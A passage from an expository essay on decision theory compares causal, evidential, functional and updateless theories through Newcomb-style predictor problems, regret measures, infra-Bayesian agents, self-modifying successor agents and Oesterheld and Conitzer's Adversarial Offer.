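The functional reading is also incomplete. Soares and Levinstein (2017) say in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that FDT outperforms its rivals when predictors are accurate, but that a full statement of the theory needs an account of when two algorithms are similar. If a predictor uses a rough model of the agent, we need such an account to decide whether the forecast depends on the agent's procedure or merely correlates with it. Without one, people who agree to use the functional reading can still disagree about whether a problem is fair.

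### Procreation

Schwarz also describes a case, Procreation, in which FDT agents fare worse than CDT agents. A woman is deciding whether to have children, knowing that it would make her miserable. She has reason to think that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. She would much rather exist and be miserable than not exist.

Suppose never existing is worth 0, a life after deciding to have children is worth 80 on average, and a life after deciding against them is worth 100 on average. Suppose also that her father certainly followed FDT, and that half the people who decide against children have them anyway.

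If she follows FDT, she supposes that her decision procedure gives her father the same answer it gives her. Deciding to have children is worth 80. Deciding against it is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, because her father would have decided against it too and she might not have been born. FDT therefore recommends having children. CDT treats her existence as settled, so it compares 100 with 80 and recommends not having children. If two people's fathers both followed FDT, the one who follows CDT has the better life.

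A supporter of FDT can object that the CDT follower benefits from a father who didn't follow CDT. Giving each person a father with the same theory as their own changes the comparison:

| | Father followed FDT | Father followed the child's own theory |
|---|---|---|
| FDT followers | 80 | 80 |
| CDT followers | 100 | 100 among those born; 50 if the unborn count as 0 |

Schwarz says he can't see a meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in his case. In the matched version, FDT agents do better on average, but only if the average includes people who were never born. Among people who exist, CDT agents still do better.

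As with the twins, changing only the daughter's theory favours CDT, while changing the father's as well can favour FDT. The case is also hard to classify as fair or unfair because, on the functional reading, it can meet the second condition for one agent and violate it for the other. An FDT follower's existence depends on how her own procedure handles the choice, but a CDT follower's existence depends on a procedure she doesn't use.

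### Excluding, weighting or winning everywhere

No theory can win on every decision problem, because predictors can pay agents for the theory they use, so we have to choose a set of problems for the test. Even among problems that reward only acts, no theory that gives a definite answer can win on all of them, because anyone can build a version of Fiona's game around it.

Soares and Fallenstein give a more general argument for choosing policies over choosing acts. An agent that chooses policies can always imitate one that reacts to each observation, but the reverse isn't true, so they conclude that the policy-chooser does better whenever the two differ. This gives us reason to expect good results across many problems without listing them. But the argument assumes that we score the whole policy in advance, and it doesn't cover predictors that punish agents for choosing policies.

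Excluding unfair problems by definition is more workable. This makes sense for someone who wants to know whether a theory gives good advice, since an agent that loses in a rigged world needn't have chosen badly. A critic of FDT argues in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that being rational won't always benefit an agent if the world gives rational agents worse payouts. The exclusion makes less sense for a designer, whose agent will meet whatever problems the world contains. Schwarz notes that an engineer who expects somebody to punish FDT agents would be wise not to build one.

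For a designer, the natural alternative is to weight each problem by how often the agent is likely to meet it, as *How can we compare decision theories?* suggests. "Newcomb's Revenge" shows why these weights matter. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes it as a mirror image of the original problem. In the Revenge, the million goes to agents that would take both boxes in the original. Every sensible agent takes both boxes in the Revenge, but only those that would also do so in the original usually find the million.

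If both predictors are right 99% of the time, the expected winnings are as follows:

| Disposition in Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $990,000 | $11,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two-box | $11,000 | $991,000 | $1,002,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares's condition excludes the Revenge because the payment depends on behaviour in another problem. Schwarz sees no reason to consider the Revenge less fair than the original. A designer doesn't have to decide who is right, because one-boxing earns more if the original is even slightly more common than the Revenge. One reader of Schwarz's post thinks the original is far more common, since people often give power or trust to those they expect not to abuse it, and seldom reward anyone for being untrustworthy.

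Schwarz replies that real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other, so their choices may not be Newcomb problems. A designer can likewise change an agent's goals instead of its decision theory. If each twin in the prisoner's dilemma values the other's payoff as much as its own, cooperating produces a total of 6 instead of 5 when the other cooperates, and 5 instead of 2 when the other defects, so CDT recommends cooperating. But this agent also cooperates with selfish defectors and gets 0 when it does, so it still matters how much weight the agent gives to others' payoffs.

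How often an agent faces a problem can depend on the decision rule being tested. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer whose program will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. She runs the program only against people she expects to pay. Suppose she always recognises payers but mistakes 0.09% of refusers for payers. In a group of 10,000 payers, everyone receives a demand and loses $1,000. In a group of 10,000 refusers, only nine receive a demand, but each of them loses $1,000,000, so the average loss across the group is $900.

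Refusing is better by $100 if the test begins when the blackmailer considers a target. If it begins when a demand arrives, and every demand has equal weight, paying is better by $999,000. Schwarz prefers to test theories on a wide range of problems, however those problems arose, and he thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better by that test. He admits that he can't prove this is the right test. By contrast, *Defending Functional Decision Theory* counts all the agents that the predictor in Bomb examines, so the one death has very little weight.

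A designer has a reason to start the analysis before any demand arrives, because her choice of rule affects how many demands the agent receives. She should therefore weight the encounters that would happen under any rule, such as a blackmailer considering the agent as a target, and then work out what each rule leads to.

### An agent that mostly meets crude predictors

Suppose a company deploys a software agent that will face 1,000 Newcomb problems. In 990 of them, a crude predictor decides whether to fill the box by looking at how agents from the same developer chose in the past, so changing this agent's decision rule doesn't affect the predictions. In the other ten, the predictor inspects the agent itself and is right 90% of the time, whichever rule the agent uses. Soares and Fallenstein use the same accuracy for programmers predicting an AI system they know well.

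The transparent box always holds $1,000. Against a crude predictor, taking both boxes therefore earns $1,000 more. Against an accurate one, taking one box earns $799,000 more if the large prize is $1,000,000, but only $600 more if it is $2,000. The totals, compared with always taking both boxes, are:

| Rule | Large prize of $1,000,000 | Large prize of $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Always take both (CDT) | $0 | $0 |
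| Always take one | +$7,000,000 | −$984,000 |
| Take one only from accurate predictors (FDT) | +$7,990,000 | +$6,000 |

EDT can lead to the second rule. If the crude predictors are as accurate as the one in Neal's example and the agent has no better evidence about its own category, EDT recommends taking one box at either prize.

The figures for FDT are for an agent that can tell the two kinds of predictor apart. An agent that can't should take one box every time if accurate predictors make up more than 0.125% of encounters when the large prize is $1,000,000, or more than 62.5% when it is $2,000. If accurate predictors make up 1% of encounters, the agent would always take one box when the prize is $1,000,000 and always take both when it is $2,000. FDT's lead over CDT would then fall to $7,000,000 with the larger prize and disappear with the smaller one.

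At the smaller prize, even the full $6,000 lead is easily lost. A single encounter with someone who recognises FDT agents and charges them more than $6,000 would erase it. So would ten encounters in which the agent mistook a crude predictor for an accurate one, if each mistake cost $1,000.

The company could estimate the mix of predictors from its records, but those records come from agents that used the old rule. If the crude predictors keep updating each developer's record, installing a new rule in all of the company's agents would eventually change the crude predictors' forecasts too. One-boxing could then be the better rule even against those predictors.

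## Regret as a measure of performance

Agents' regret is how much more they would have earned by choosing differently, which a company can work out from their past records. People who design learning algorithms like this measure because they don't need to know in advance how common each problem will be. But they do need to choose an alternative to compare the agents' choices with, and when others can predict the agents, that choice can reverse the ranking of decision theories.

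### Savage's table

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret, a rule for agents that have no probabilities. The agent lists its acts and the possible states of the world. In each state, an act's regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best act. The agent picks the act whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose an agent may keep $10 or swap it for a box that holds either $100 or nothing. If it keeps the $10, its regret is $90 when the box is full. If it swaps, its regret is $10 when the box is empty. An agent that follows minimax regret therefore swaps, while one that considers only the worst payoff keeps the $10.

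In Newcomb's problem the regrets are:

| | Box full | Box empty | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The rule recommends two-boxing for the same reason that CDT does, since each column holds the contents of the box fixed. Savage's method assumes that the states don't depend on the acts. The regrets also change with the choice of states. If the states are "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong", one-boxing has regrets of $0 and $1,001,000, and two-boxing has regrets of $999,000 and $0. The rule still recommends two-boxing, because its largest regret is $2,000 smaller. If the predictor never errs, the agent can delete the second state, and the rule then recommends one-boxing, whose regret is $999,000 smaller.

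A defender of CDT will object that "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong" aren't proper states, because once the box is filled, the agent's own act settles which is true. This objection assumes that states must not depend causally on the act. A defender of EDT can require evidential independence instead, and reject "full" and "empty" as states.

### Two ways to look back

When an agent faces the same problem many times, the usual alternative is the best single act, repeated in every round. Let uₜ be the payoff in round t, which may depend on everything the agent has done so far, and let a₁, a₂, … be the acts it actually chose. Its external regret after T rounds is

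max over a of Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ).

For each round, the first sum replaces the agent's act with the alternative act a but keeps the agent's actual history, and so the environment's response to that history, unchanged. An algorithm has no regret if its total regret grows more slowly than T, so that its average regret per round approaches zero.

External regret works well when the agent's actions don't affect the environment. Someone who decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella can compare her record with always carrying one, because the weather would have been the same. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that external regret makes little sense when the environment reacts. It then compares the agent with someone who plays a different sequence of actions while the environment keeps responding to the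 original one, which nobody could do. If choosing one action always reduces the next round's reward to zero, whatever the agent does in that round, an algorithm that keeps choosing it will even have almost no external regret, because the alternatives would have earned nothing in those rounds either.

They propose policy regret instead, which lets the environment respond to the alternative:

max over a of Σ uₜ(a, …, a) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ).

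Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem every day against a predictor. The predictor guesses the agent's first choice correctly, and after that it predicts that the agent will repeat its choice from the day before. It is therefore never wrong about an agent that always makes the same choice.

An agent that always takes one box finds $1 million in it every day. Taking both boxes with the same contents would have paid $1,001,000, so its external regret is $1,000 a day. But if it had taken both boxes every day, the predictor would have left the opaque one empty, so it has no policy regret. An agent that always takes both boxes finds the opaque one empty and gets $1,000 a day. Taking only the empty box would have paid nothing, so its external regret is zero. Taking one box every day would have paid $1 million a day, so its policy regret is $999,000 a day.

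| | Earnings per round | External regret per round | Policy regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Always take both boxes | $1,000 | $0 | $999,000 |

An agent that switches between one-boxing and two-boxing can't do well on both measures. Each round of one-boxing adds $1,000 to its external regret against constant two-boxing, and each round of two-boxing adds $999,000 to its policy regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) states a general theorem that some environments force this choice. In the paper's example, an agent that has just played the same act twice gets 1/2 for repeating it and 1 for switching, while an agent whose last two acts differed gets 0. Constant play earns 1/2 a round but has an external regret of 1/2 a round, and alternating every round earns nothing but has no external regret. However,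 switching after every second round keeps both regrets low in that game, so repeated Newcomb illustrates the conflict more clearly.

The figures in the table depend on the predictor using earlier rounds, because the formula for external regret then holds the contents of the box fixed. If the predictor instead reads the agent afresh each day, whoever writes the payoff function decides which choice external regret favours. If the function takes the contents of the box as given, external regret again favours two-boxing. But if it assigns $1,000,000 to one-boxing and $1,000 to two-boxing, as a perfect predictor ensures, external regret, too, favours one-boxing.

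Neal excludes repeated play from the standard problem so that participants have no motive to influence later forecasts, as they would if the predictor remembered their choices. With such a predictor, a CDT agent that cares about its total winnings would take one box on every day but the last, since giving up $1,000 today causes a gain of $1,000,000 tomorrow. It would take both boxes every day if the predictor had made all its forecasts before the first day, or if the agent considered only the current day's winnings.

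### Predictors that forget and predictors that never forgive

An agent that doesn't know how its predictor works has to learn by trying things. Arora and colleagues show how it can do this if the predictor looks back over only a limited number of rounds. The agent should play each act for a long block of rounds and learn only from the average payoff in that block.

A one-day experiment is misleading against the predictor that predicts the agent will repeat its last choice. An agent that switches from taking one box to taking both gets $1,001,000 on the first day but only $1,000 on each day after that, so it averages $11,000 a day over a block of 100 days. If it then switches back to one box for 100 days, it gets nothing on the first day and $1,000,000 on each of the others, an average of $990,000 a day.

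If an agent chooses among a fixed number of acts over T rounds, suitable block lengths keep its policy regret from growing faster than T to the power 2/3, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average per round therefore goes to zero, but slowly. Playing a thousand times as many rounds lowers the bound on average regret only about tenfold.

No algorithm can offer such a guarantee against every environment with unlimited memory. Any algorithm has a positive probability p of opening with some particular act. Suppose the environment gives the agent a loss of 1 in every later round if it opened with that act, and no loss otherwise. The agent's expected loss over T rounds is about pT, while an agent that had played a different act from the start would have lost nothing. Learning the rule doesn't help, because the agent can't undo its first act. Its external regret is still zero, because nothing it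 does after the first round affects its payoff.

An agent can't recover from a mistake if a predictor examines it once and then permanently fills or empties its boxes. Nor can it recover in the Bomb case, where a mistaken experiment kills it. Learning guarantees hold only in environments that allow recovery, so a designer who expects irreversible penalties has to rely on what she knows beforehand.

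External regret and policy regret conflict less when the other party also learns gradually. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* proves that if both players use algorithms with no external regret, and neither algorithm changes its behaviour much in response to the other's last few moves, then both players also end up with no policy regret. Newcomb's predictor fails the second condition because a single choice can make it leave the box empty instead of filling it.

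### Guarding against the worst case

A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to complete descriptions of its environment, and most guarantees about its performance assume that one of those descriptions is true. Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop an alternative called infra-Bayesianism, argued on the podcast AXRP (2021) that this assumption can't hold for an agent that must reason about itself, because no agent can contain a perfect model of itself. The same problem arises when the environment contains a predictor, because a full description of the predictor would include a description of the agent.

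An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, with no weights for how likely each one is. The agent finds each policy's lowest expected result across the set and follows the policy for which that result is highest. An agent using Savage's rule swaps its $10 for the unknown box, but an infra-Bayesian agent with no further information keeps the $10.

Regret measures how well an agent learns. It is the amount by which the agent's reward falls short of what the true hypothesis guarantees. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves upper and lower bounds on regret for repeated choices. Hypotheses can be very incomplete. Some of those in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) include only a recommended act for each situation and a guaranteed minimum for that act's expected reward plus a value placed on what comes next, with no predictions about other acts.

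In the discussion under *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, a defender of the theory explains why it doesn't use minimax regret to choose acts. Minimax regret works badly with learning, and even in simple repeated choices, using it means tacitly assuming that the environment doesn't respond to the agent.

The post also shows how to represent a perfect predictor. The hypothesis includes one possible world for each policy that the predictor might have forecast. If the agent does something that contradicts the forecast, that world stops and adds nothing to the agent's losses. Scaling the losses so that $1,000,000 counts as 0 and $1,000 as 1, Newcomb's problem becomes:

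| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0 | Contradiction, 0 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | Contradiction, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent takes one box. Impossible worlds have a loss of 0, which is as good as the best real outcome, so they can't count against a policy. FDT needs to suppose what would follow if a procedure gave a different output, and assigning this loss to impossible worlds replaces that supposition.

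The same method recommends the best policy in most of the predictor problems discussed so far:

| Problem | Infra-Bayesian recommendation | Best policy in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take one box | Yes |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Yes |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | Yes |
| Both boxes transparent, forecast about an empty box | Take one if it is empty, both if it is full | Yes |
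| Both boxes transparent, forecast about a full box | Take both if it is empty, either choice if it is full | Not reliably |
| The same, but the predictor sometimes fills the box for two-boxers | Take one if it is full | Yes, given enough rounds |

The fifth problem is the familiar one in which the predictor provides the million only for agents that would leave the extra $1,000. Suppose an agent plans to take one box if it sees the million. In the worst world, the predictor wrongly expects it to take both and leaves the box empty. The agent never sees a full box, so it never contradicts the forecast, and this world doesn't stop. The agent expects an empty box whatever it plans to do with a full one, so it has no reason to prefer one-boxing.

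Occasional errors by the predictor solve the problem. If the predictor fills the box 1% of the time for agents it expects to take both, the agent will eventually see a full box, take only that one, and contradict the false forecast. The chance that a false forecast goes uncontradicted is 37% after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. Over enough rounds, the plan to take one box does best.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* calls the missing condition pseudocausality. A problem fails this condition if some inferior policy differs from an optimal one only in situations that never arise under the inferior policy. When a problem meets the condition, the best loss in the infra-Bayesian model approaches the best loss in the real problem as the number of rounds grows. To have low regret, a learner that starts with this model among its hypotheses must then adopt the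 best policy. But the theorem assumes that every round starts afresh, so it doesn't cover a predictor that penalizes the learner in all later rounds for an earlier choice.

### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a small working version of such an agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). They did so partly because Bell, Linsefors and colleagues had shown in 2021 that learning algorithms that estimate the value of each act can settle on a policy only if its acts are best given that the agent follows that policy. Around predictors, such a policy may earn less than other policies would.

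The first test of worst-case choice uses two slot machines. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile process picks new probabilities in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Its regret is at most 0.3 a round, which occurs when the first machine's probability is 0.7 and the second's is 0.4. An agent that always plays the first machine can have a regret of 0.5 a round.

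The Bayesian agents that do worse here put all their prior probability on one corner of the permitted range. The experimenters acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second machine. The infra-Bayesian agent would keep playing that machine even if the first one paid better for a long time, because a hostile process might be luring it away.

In the Newcomb experiment, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent takes one box with probability p. A predictor of accuracy α reads p and forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The agent's expected winnings are therefore

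10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p).

Raising p increases this sum if 10(2α − 1) > 1, which means the accuracy α must be above 0.55. In simulations of 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box above that threshold and both boxes below it, and earned the best possible average.

This is weak evidence for the theory, because the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start and had nothing to learn. Guarding against the worst case also played no part, since there was only one environment to consider. The agent succeeded because its designers let the forecast depend on its policy. As the designers note, an EDT agent would also take one box, though they think it would do so for the wrong reason. A CDT agent that chose its policy before the forecast would also take one box.

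The experiment with traps is more informative. One machine pays with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the agent occasionally loses 1,000 on the better-paying machine. The reported regrets are consistent with a 1% chance of this loss on each of 100 plays. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent prepares for the worse possibility. In the table, each agent plays the machine that looks best by its own standard.

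| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does no better than a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs, but it avoids the disasters that a Bayesian agent with badly wrong beliefs suffers. In mostly safe worlds, this caution increases its regret. Playing the poorer machine 100 times gives a regret of 40, so a regret of 39.6 means that the agent hardly ever played the better one. Aryal and colleagues admit that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so they haven't shown that it learns to avoid such losses.

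### Testing what promises a high reward

All these forms of regret require a figure for what an agent would have earned by doing something else. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, try to avoid this requirement by judging an agent only by the rewards it actually receives over a long series of decisions.

In each round the agent chooses an act and estimates its reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an act and promises a reward. A rational agent must meet two conditions:

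1. In the long run, its estimates don't exceed its actual rewards on average.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

An auction can produce such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to the money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that predict too much reward run out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance that shrinks over time but whose total grows without limit, so even a discredited hypothesis can eventually afford another test.

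In repeated Newcomb with a perfect predictor, one hypothesis recommends taking one box and promises $1,000,000. The agent receives that amount whenever it tests the hypothesis, so it can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times. After the last rejection, the agent's estimates are at least $1,000,000, and the first condition requires its average reward to match them. It must therefore take one box in nearly every round. When the agent tests a hypothesis that promises $1,001,000 for taking both boxes, it receives only $1,000.

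This argument requires the predictor to foresee the tests as well. If an agent usually takes both boxes and the predictor knows only its habits, the opaque box will be empty on the few days when the agent tries one-boxing, so the tests will count against it.

Oesterheld and colleagues reject regret as a standard of rationality partly because, in one Newcomb problem, minimising regret also minimises the agent's expected reward. Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box. One-boxing pays 1/4 + p/2, and two-boxing pays p/4 more. The agent's expected reward is therefore 1/4 + p/2 + (1 − p)p/4, and its regret compared with two-boxing is p²/4.

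| Probability of taking one box | Expected reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

In their other example, an agent chooses between a certain 1/2 and an option that pays 1 only if the agent's program chooses the certain 1/2. A deterministic agent that takes the 1/2 has a regret of 1/2, because the other option would have paid 1 with the forecast held fixed. If it takes the other option, it gets nothing and its regret is again 1/2. Randomising in a way the environment can't predict would reduce regret, but they don't think rationality should require a source of random numbers. Under their own criterion, an agent learns to take the 1/2.

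Two agents that meet this criterion can settle into mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas algorithms that minimise external regret end up defecting. But the two agents can also settle near any other outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone, so meeting the criterion doesn't ensure cooperation. The guarantees also hold only in the limit, after any number of harmful tests, so they are useless for a single encounter with a bomb.

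### Choices one foresees regretting

Philosophers have also used regret to judge single choices, by asking whether the agent can foresee wishing she had chosen differently. *No Regrets*, the paper that introduced the baseball bets, takes from an Édith Piaf song the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. Arntzenius develops this into a principle he calls Desire Reflection. In Schwarz's informal version, if something is desirable given every possible answer to a question, it is already desirable before the answer is known. The principle allows for foreseeable changes of taste, so it concerns only regrets that come from learning more.

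The relevant question in Newcomb's problem is whether the opaque box is full. A woman who takes one box and will later see inside both knows that she will wish she had taken both, whatever she finds. EDT recommends one-boxing before she learns the answer but two-boxing given either answer, so Arntzenius concludes that EDT violates the principle. CDT recommends two-boxing throughout. In the baseball case, the EDT bettor likewise prefers to bet on the Yankees before the announcement but knows that either announcement will make her prefer the Red Sox.

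Schwarz at first doubted that EDT breaks any such principle. In *Desire Reflection*, he sketches a proof that an agent who trusts her own future beliefs must also satisfy a version of the principle for desires. If she supposes that an act will have value x for her tomorrow, it has value x for her today. EDT satisfies this principle in Newcomb's problem. If she supposes that the opaque box is full, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 to her today and will be worth the same tomorrow.

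The conflict appears only when the agent compares two acts. Because EDT gives the full box a different probability for each act, two-boxing can be better given each answer and worse overall. Schwarz later argued that EDT's defenders must explain what is wrong with a principle that forbids this for ordinary questions, such as what is in a box. They can reply that the probabilities of the answers depend on the act, but they and CDT's defenders already disagree about whether that kind of dependence should matter.

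The maxim also causes trouble for CDT in other problems. In Death in Damascus, an agent who decides on Aleppo gains evidence that Death is waiting there and wishes she had chosen Damascus, and vice versa. Unless she can toss a coin that Death can't predict, she can foresee regretting either choice, so a strict ban on foreseeable regret would rule out both. Arntzenius finds both standard theories unsatisfactory and proposes a new one, from which standard game theory follows under certain conditions.

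Even in Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer can foresee wishing that the predictor had found her to be a one-boxer. This doesn't violate Desire Reflection, because by the time she chooses, she can no longer change what the predictor found. A designer who installs a two-boxing rule before the predictor examines the agent can still change what it will find. If she knows that the predictor is accurate, she can foresee wishing that she had installed a one-boxing rule instead.

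## Judging a theory by its own standard

An agent that can rewrite its own code, or build another agent to act for it, has to choose a decision rule, as a designer does. It will use the theory it already follows to make that choice. One way to judge a theory without an outside standard is therefore to check whether an agent using it to choose a theory would choose the same one. A theory that passes this test is self-recommending. A second test is whether the theory recommends accepting offers on which the agent could foresee losing money.

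### The successor a CDT agent would build

Suppose a CDT agent may change its decision rule at 7:00 and will play Newcomb's problem at noon. A predictor will examine its code at 8:00 and is right 99% of the time, whichever rule it finds. At 7:00 the agent can reason as follows:

1. The examination comes after the change, so the forecast is among the effects of what the agent does now.
2. If it keeps its rule, it will take both boxes at noon. The predictor will probably foresee this, so keeping the rule is worth $11,000.
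3. If it installs a rule that takes one box, the predictor will probably foresee that instead, so the change is worth $990,000.
4. CDT recommends the act with the best expected effects, so the agent should install the one-boxing rule.

The answer is different if the predictor examined the code at 6:00. Nothing the agent does at 7:00 can then change what is in the opaque box, so adopting a one-boxing rule would gain it nothing and cost it $1,000. The agent keeps its old rule, even if the predictor knew at 6:00 that the agent would have a chance to change it.

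An agent that expects both kinds of predictor will want its successor to take one box if the predictor examined the agent after 7:00, and both boxes if the forecast comes from an earlier examination. *Son of CDT*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, describes this successor and says that the moment of its creation has a "magical significance" for it. Yudkowsky argues in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* that an AI built to take both boxes will rewrite itself to take one if it considers in advance that it might face the problem, but this is true only of forecasts that the rewriting can still affect.

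The successor still treats 7:00 as special, and any agents it builds will also ask whether the predictor's knowledge of them dates from before or after then. This date can make a large difference to otherwise identical agents. Suppose one CDT agent changes its rule on Monday and another on Wednesday, and a predictor examines both on Tuesday. The first will take one box and average $990,000, while the second will take both and average $11,000.

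The successor isn't an FDT agent either. It cooperates with copies made from it after 7:00, because choosing a cooperative rule causes those copies to cooperate. But it defects against a twin that already existed, since nothing it did at 7:00 changed the twin's code. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who obtains an agent's original code before the agent can modify itself. A CDT agent will modify itself into an agent that still pays, because it treats the blackmailer's forecast as something it can't influence.

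### When EDT and updateless agents would change

An EDT agent already takes one box in the original Newcomb's problem, so it has no reason to change its rule unless both boxes are transparent. In that case, it will take both boxes once it sees the million. Before it looks, it expects the predictor to have foreseen this, so it values its own rule at $11,000. A rule that takes one box on seeing the million is worth $990,010, so EDT recommends paying up to $979,010 to switch.

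Philosophers call this binding. As Schwarz explains, when an agent binds itself to an act, its future self carries out the plan without deciding anything. A CDT agent must bind itself before the forecast to gain anything. But an EDT agent that hasn't looked inside the boxes will bind itself even after the predictor has filled them, because binding itself to one-boxing is evidence that the predictor foresaw a one-boxer.

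An updateless agent has no such deadline. It judges its policy by the same starting beliefs before the forecast, after it and while looking at the million, so the policy that came out best at first still comes out best. In the transparent version of the problem, the three kinds of agent would respond to a chance to change their rules as follows:

| When the agent can change its rule | CDT | EDT | Updateless choice |
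|---|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast | Changes to one-boxing | Changes to one-boxing | Keeps its rule and takes one box |
| After the forecast, before looking | Keeps its rule and takes both | Changes to one-boxing | Keeps its rule and takes one box |
| After seeing the million | Keeps its rule and takes both | Keeps its rule and takes both | Keeps its rule and takes one box |

Of the theories compared here, only updateless choice recommends itself at every stage. This alone is little reason to favor it, because bad rules can also recommend themselves. Alphabetical decision theory, which picks whichever option comes first alphabetically, would choose "adopt alphabetical decision theory" over "adopt causal decision theory", and "keep this rule" over "replace this rule". A rule of refusing any change to the rule and otherwise taking the worst option would also pass.

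Failing the test isn't conclusive either. If someone pays $2,000,000 to every agent that drops its theory, then under any theory, including updateless choice, an agent that values money should take the offer, unless the theory forbids the change. Whether an agent should keep its theory therefore depends on the problems it expects to face, and a CDT agent that expects never to meet a predictor has no reason to change.

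Causal decision theorists can also accept what the CDT agent does at 7:00. Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. Two-boxers can agree and still take both boxes at noon if they made no commitment. The philosophers Derek Parfit and David Gauthier disagreed on the separate question of whether an act is rational because it comes from a disposition that was rational to adopt.

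### Two boxes at a dollar each

Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem can say that they made the best of what the predictor left them. They also avoid losing money on the game, since a CDT agent that expects an empty box won't pay more than $1,000 to play. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) therefore looked for a problem in which a CDT agent gives money to someone else when it could decline to play.

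In the "Adversarial Offer", a seller has two closed boxes priced at $1 each, and the buyer may purchase at most one. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to take. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer has no source of randomness that she can't predict.

Let p₀ be the buyer's probability, before choosing, that the seller predicted no purchase. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that she predicted the first box and the second box. The first box contains money unless she predicted that the buyer would take it, and the same goes for the second, so

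P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁.

The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1. At least one of the boxes must therefore have a probability of 1/2 or more of containing money. CDT holds that probability fixed when it evaluates a purchase, so it values that box at

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

or more. Buying nothing is worth $0, so CDT recommends a purchase whatever the buyer's exact beliefs are.

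But the box a buyer actually chooses contains money only 25% of the time. The average result is

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25,

and the seller makes 25 cents per sale. EDT conditions on the purchase, arrives at this figure and recommends buying nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer say that other theories that recommend one-boxing do the same, including FDT.

The CDT buyer agrees with the seller as soon as it has paid. Knowing which box it chose, it concludes that the box is probably empty and values it at 75 cents. Anticipating this doesn't settle the choice. If the buyer becomes sure that it will take the first box, it will give the second at least a 75% chance of containing money and expect to gain at least $1.25 from buying it, after paying the price. If it switches to the second box, the first looks better for the same reason.

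Sellers have a reason to set up such offers because they can profit from them, whereas nobody has a similar reason to set up Newcomb's problem, where the predictor gives money away. An agent's owner may not care how CDT performs in a game that nobody will ever run, but would find it harder to dismiss one that somebody profits from running.

### Paying to avoid the choice

The loss in the Adversarial Offer is only an average, and Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that the two theories disagree about which average matters. They therefore add a stage in which the loss is certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. She hasn't tried to predict whether the buyer will pay this fee, and the buyer can't commit on Monday to any choice on Tuesday.

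A CDT agent pays the 20 cents on Monday, when it treats its own later purchase like any other uncertain event. It knows that it will buy a box on Tuesday if it doesn't pay, and that the seller will probably have predicted which one, so it expects to lose 25 cents. But an agent that refused both offers would have lost nothing.

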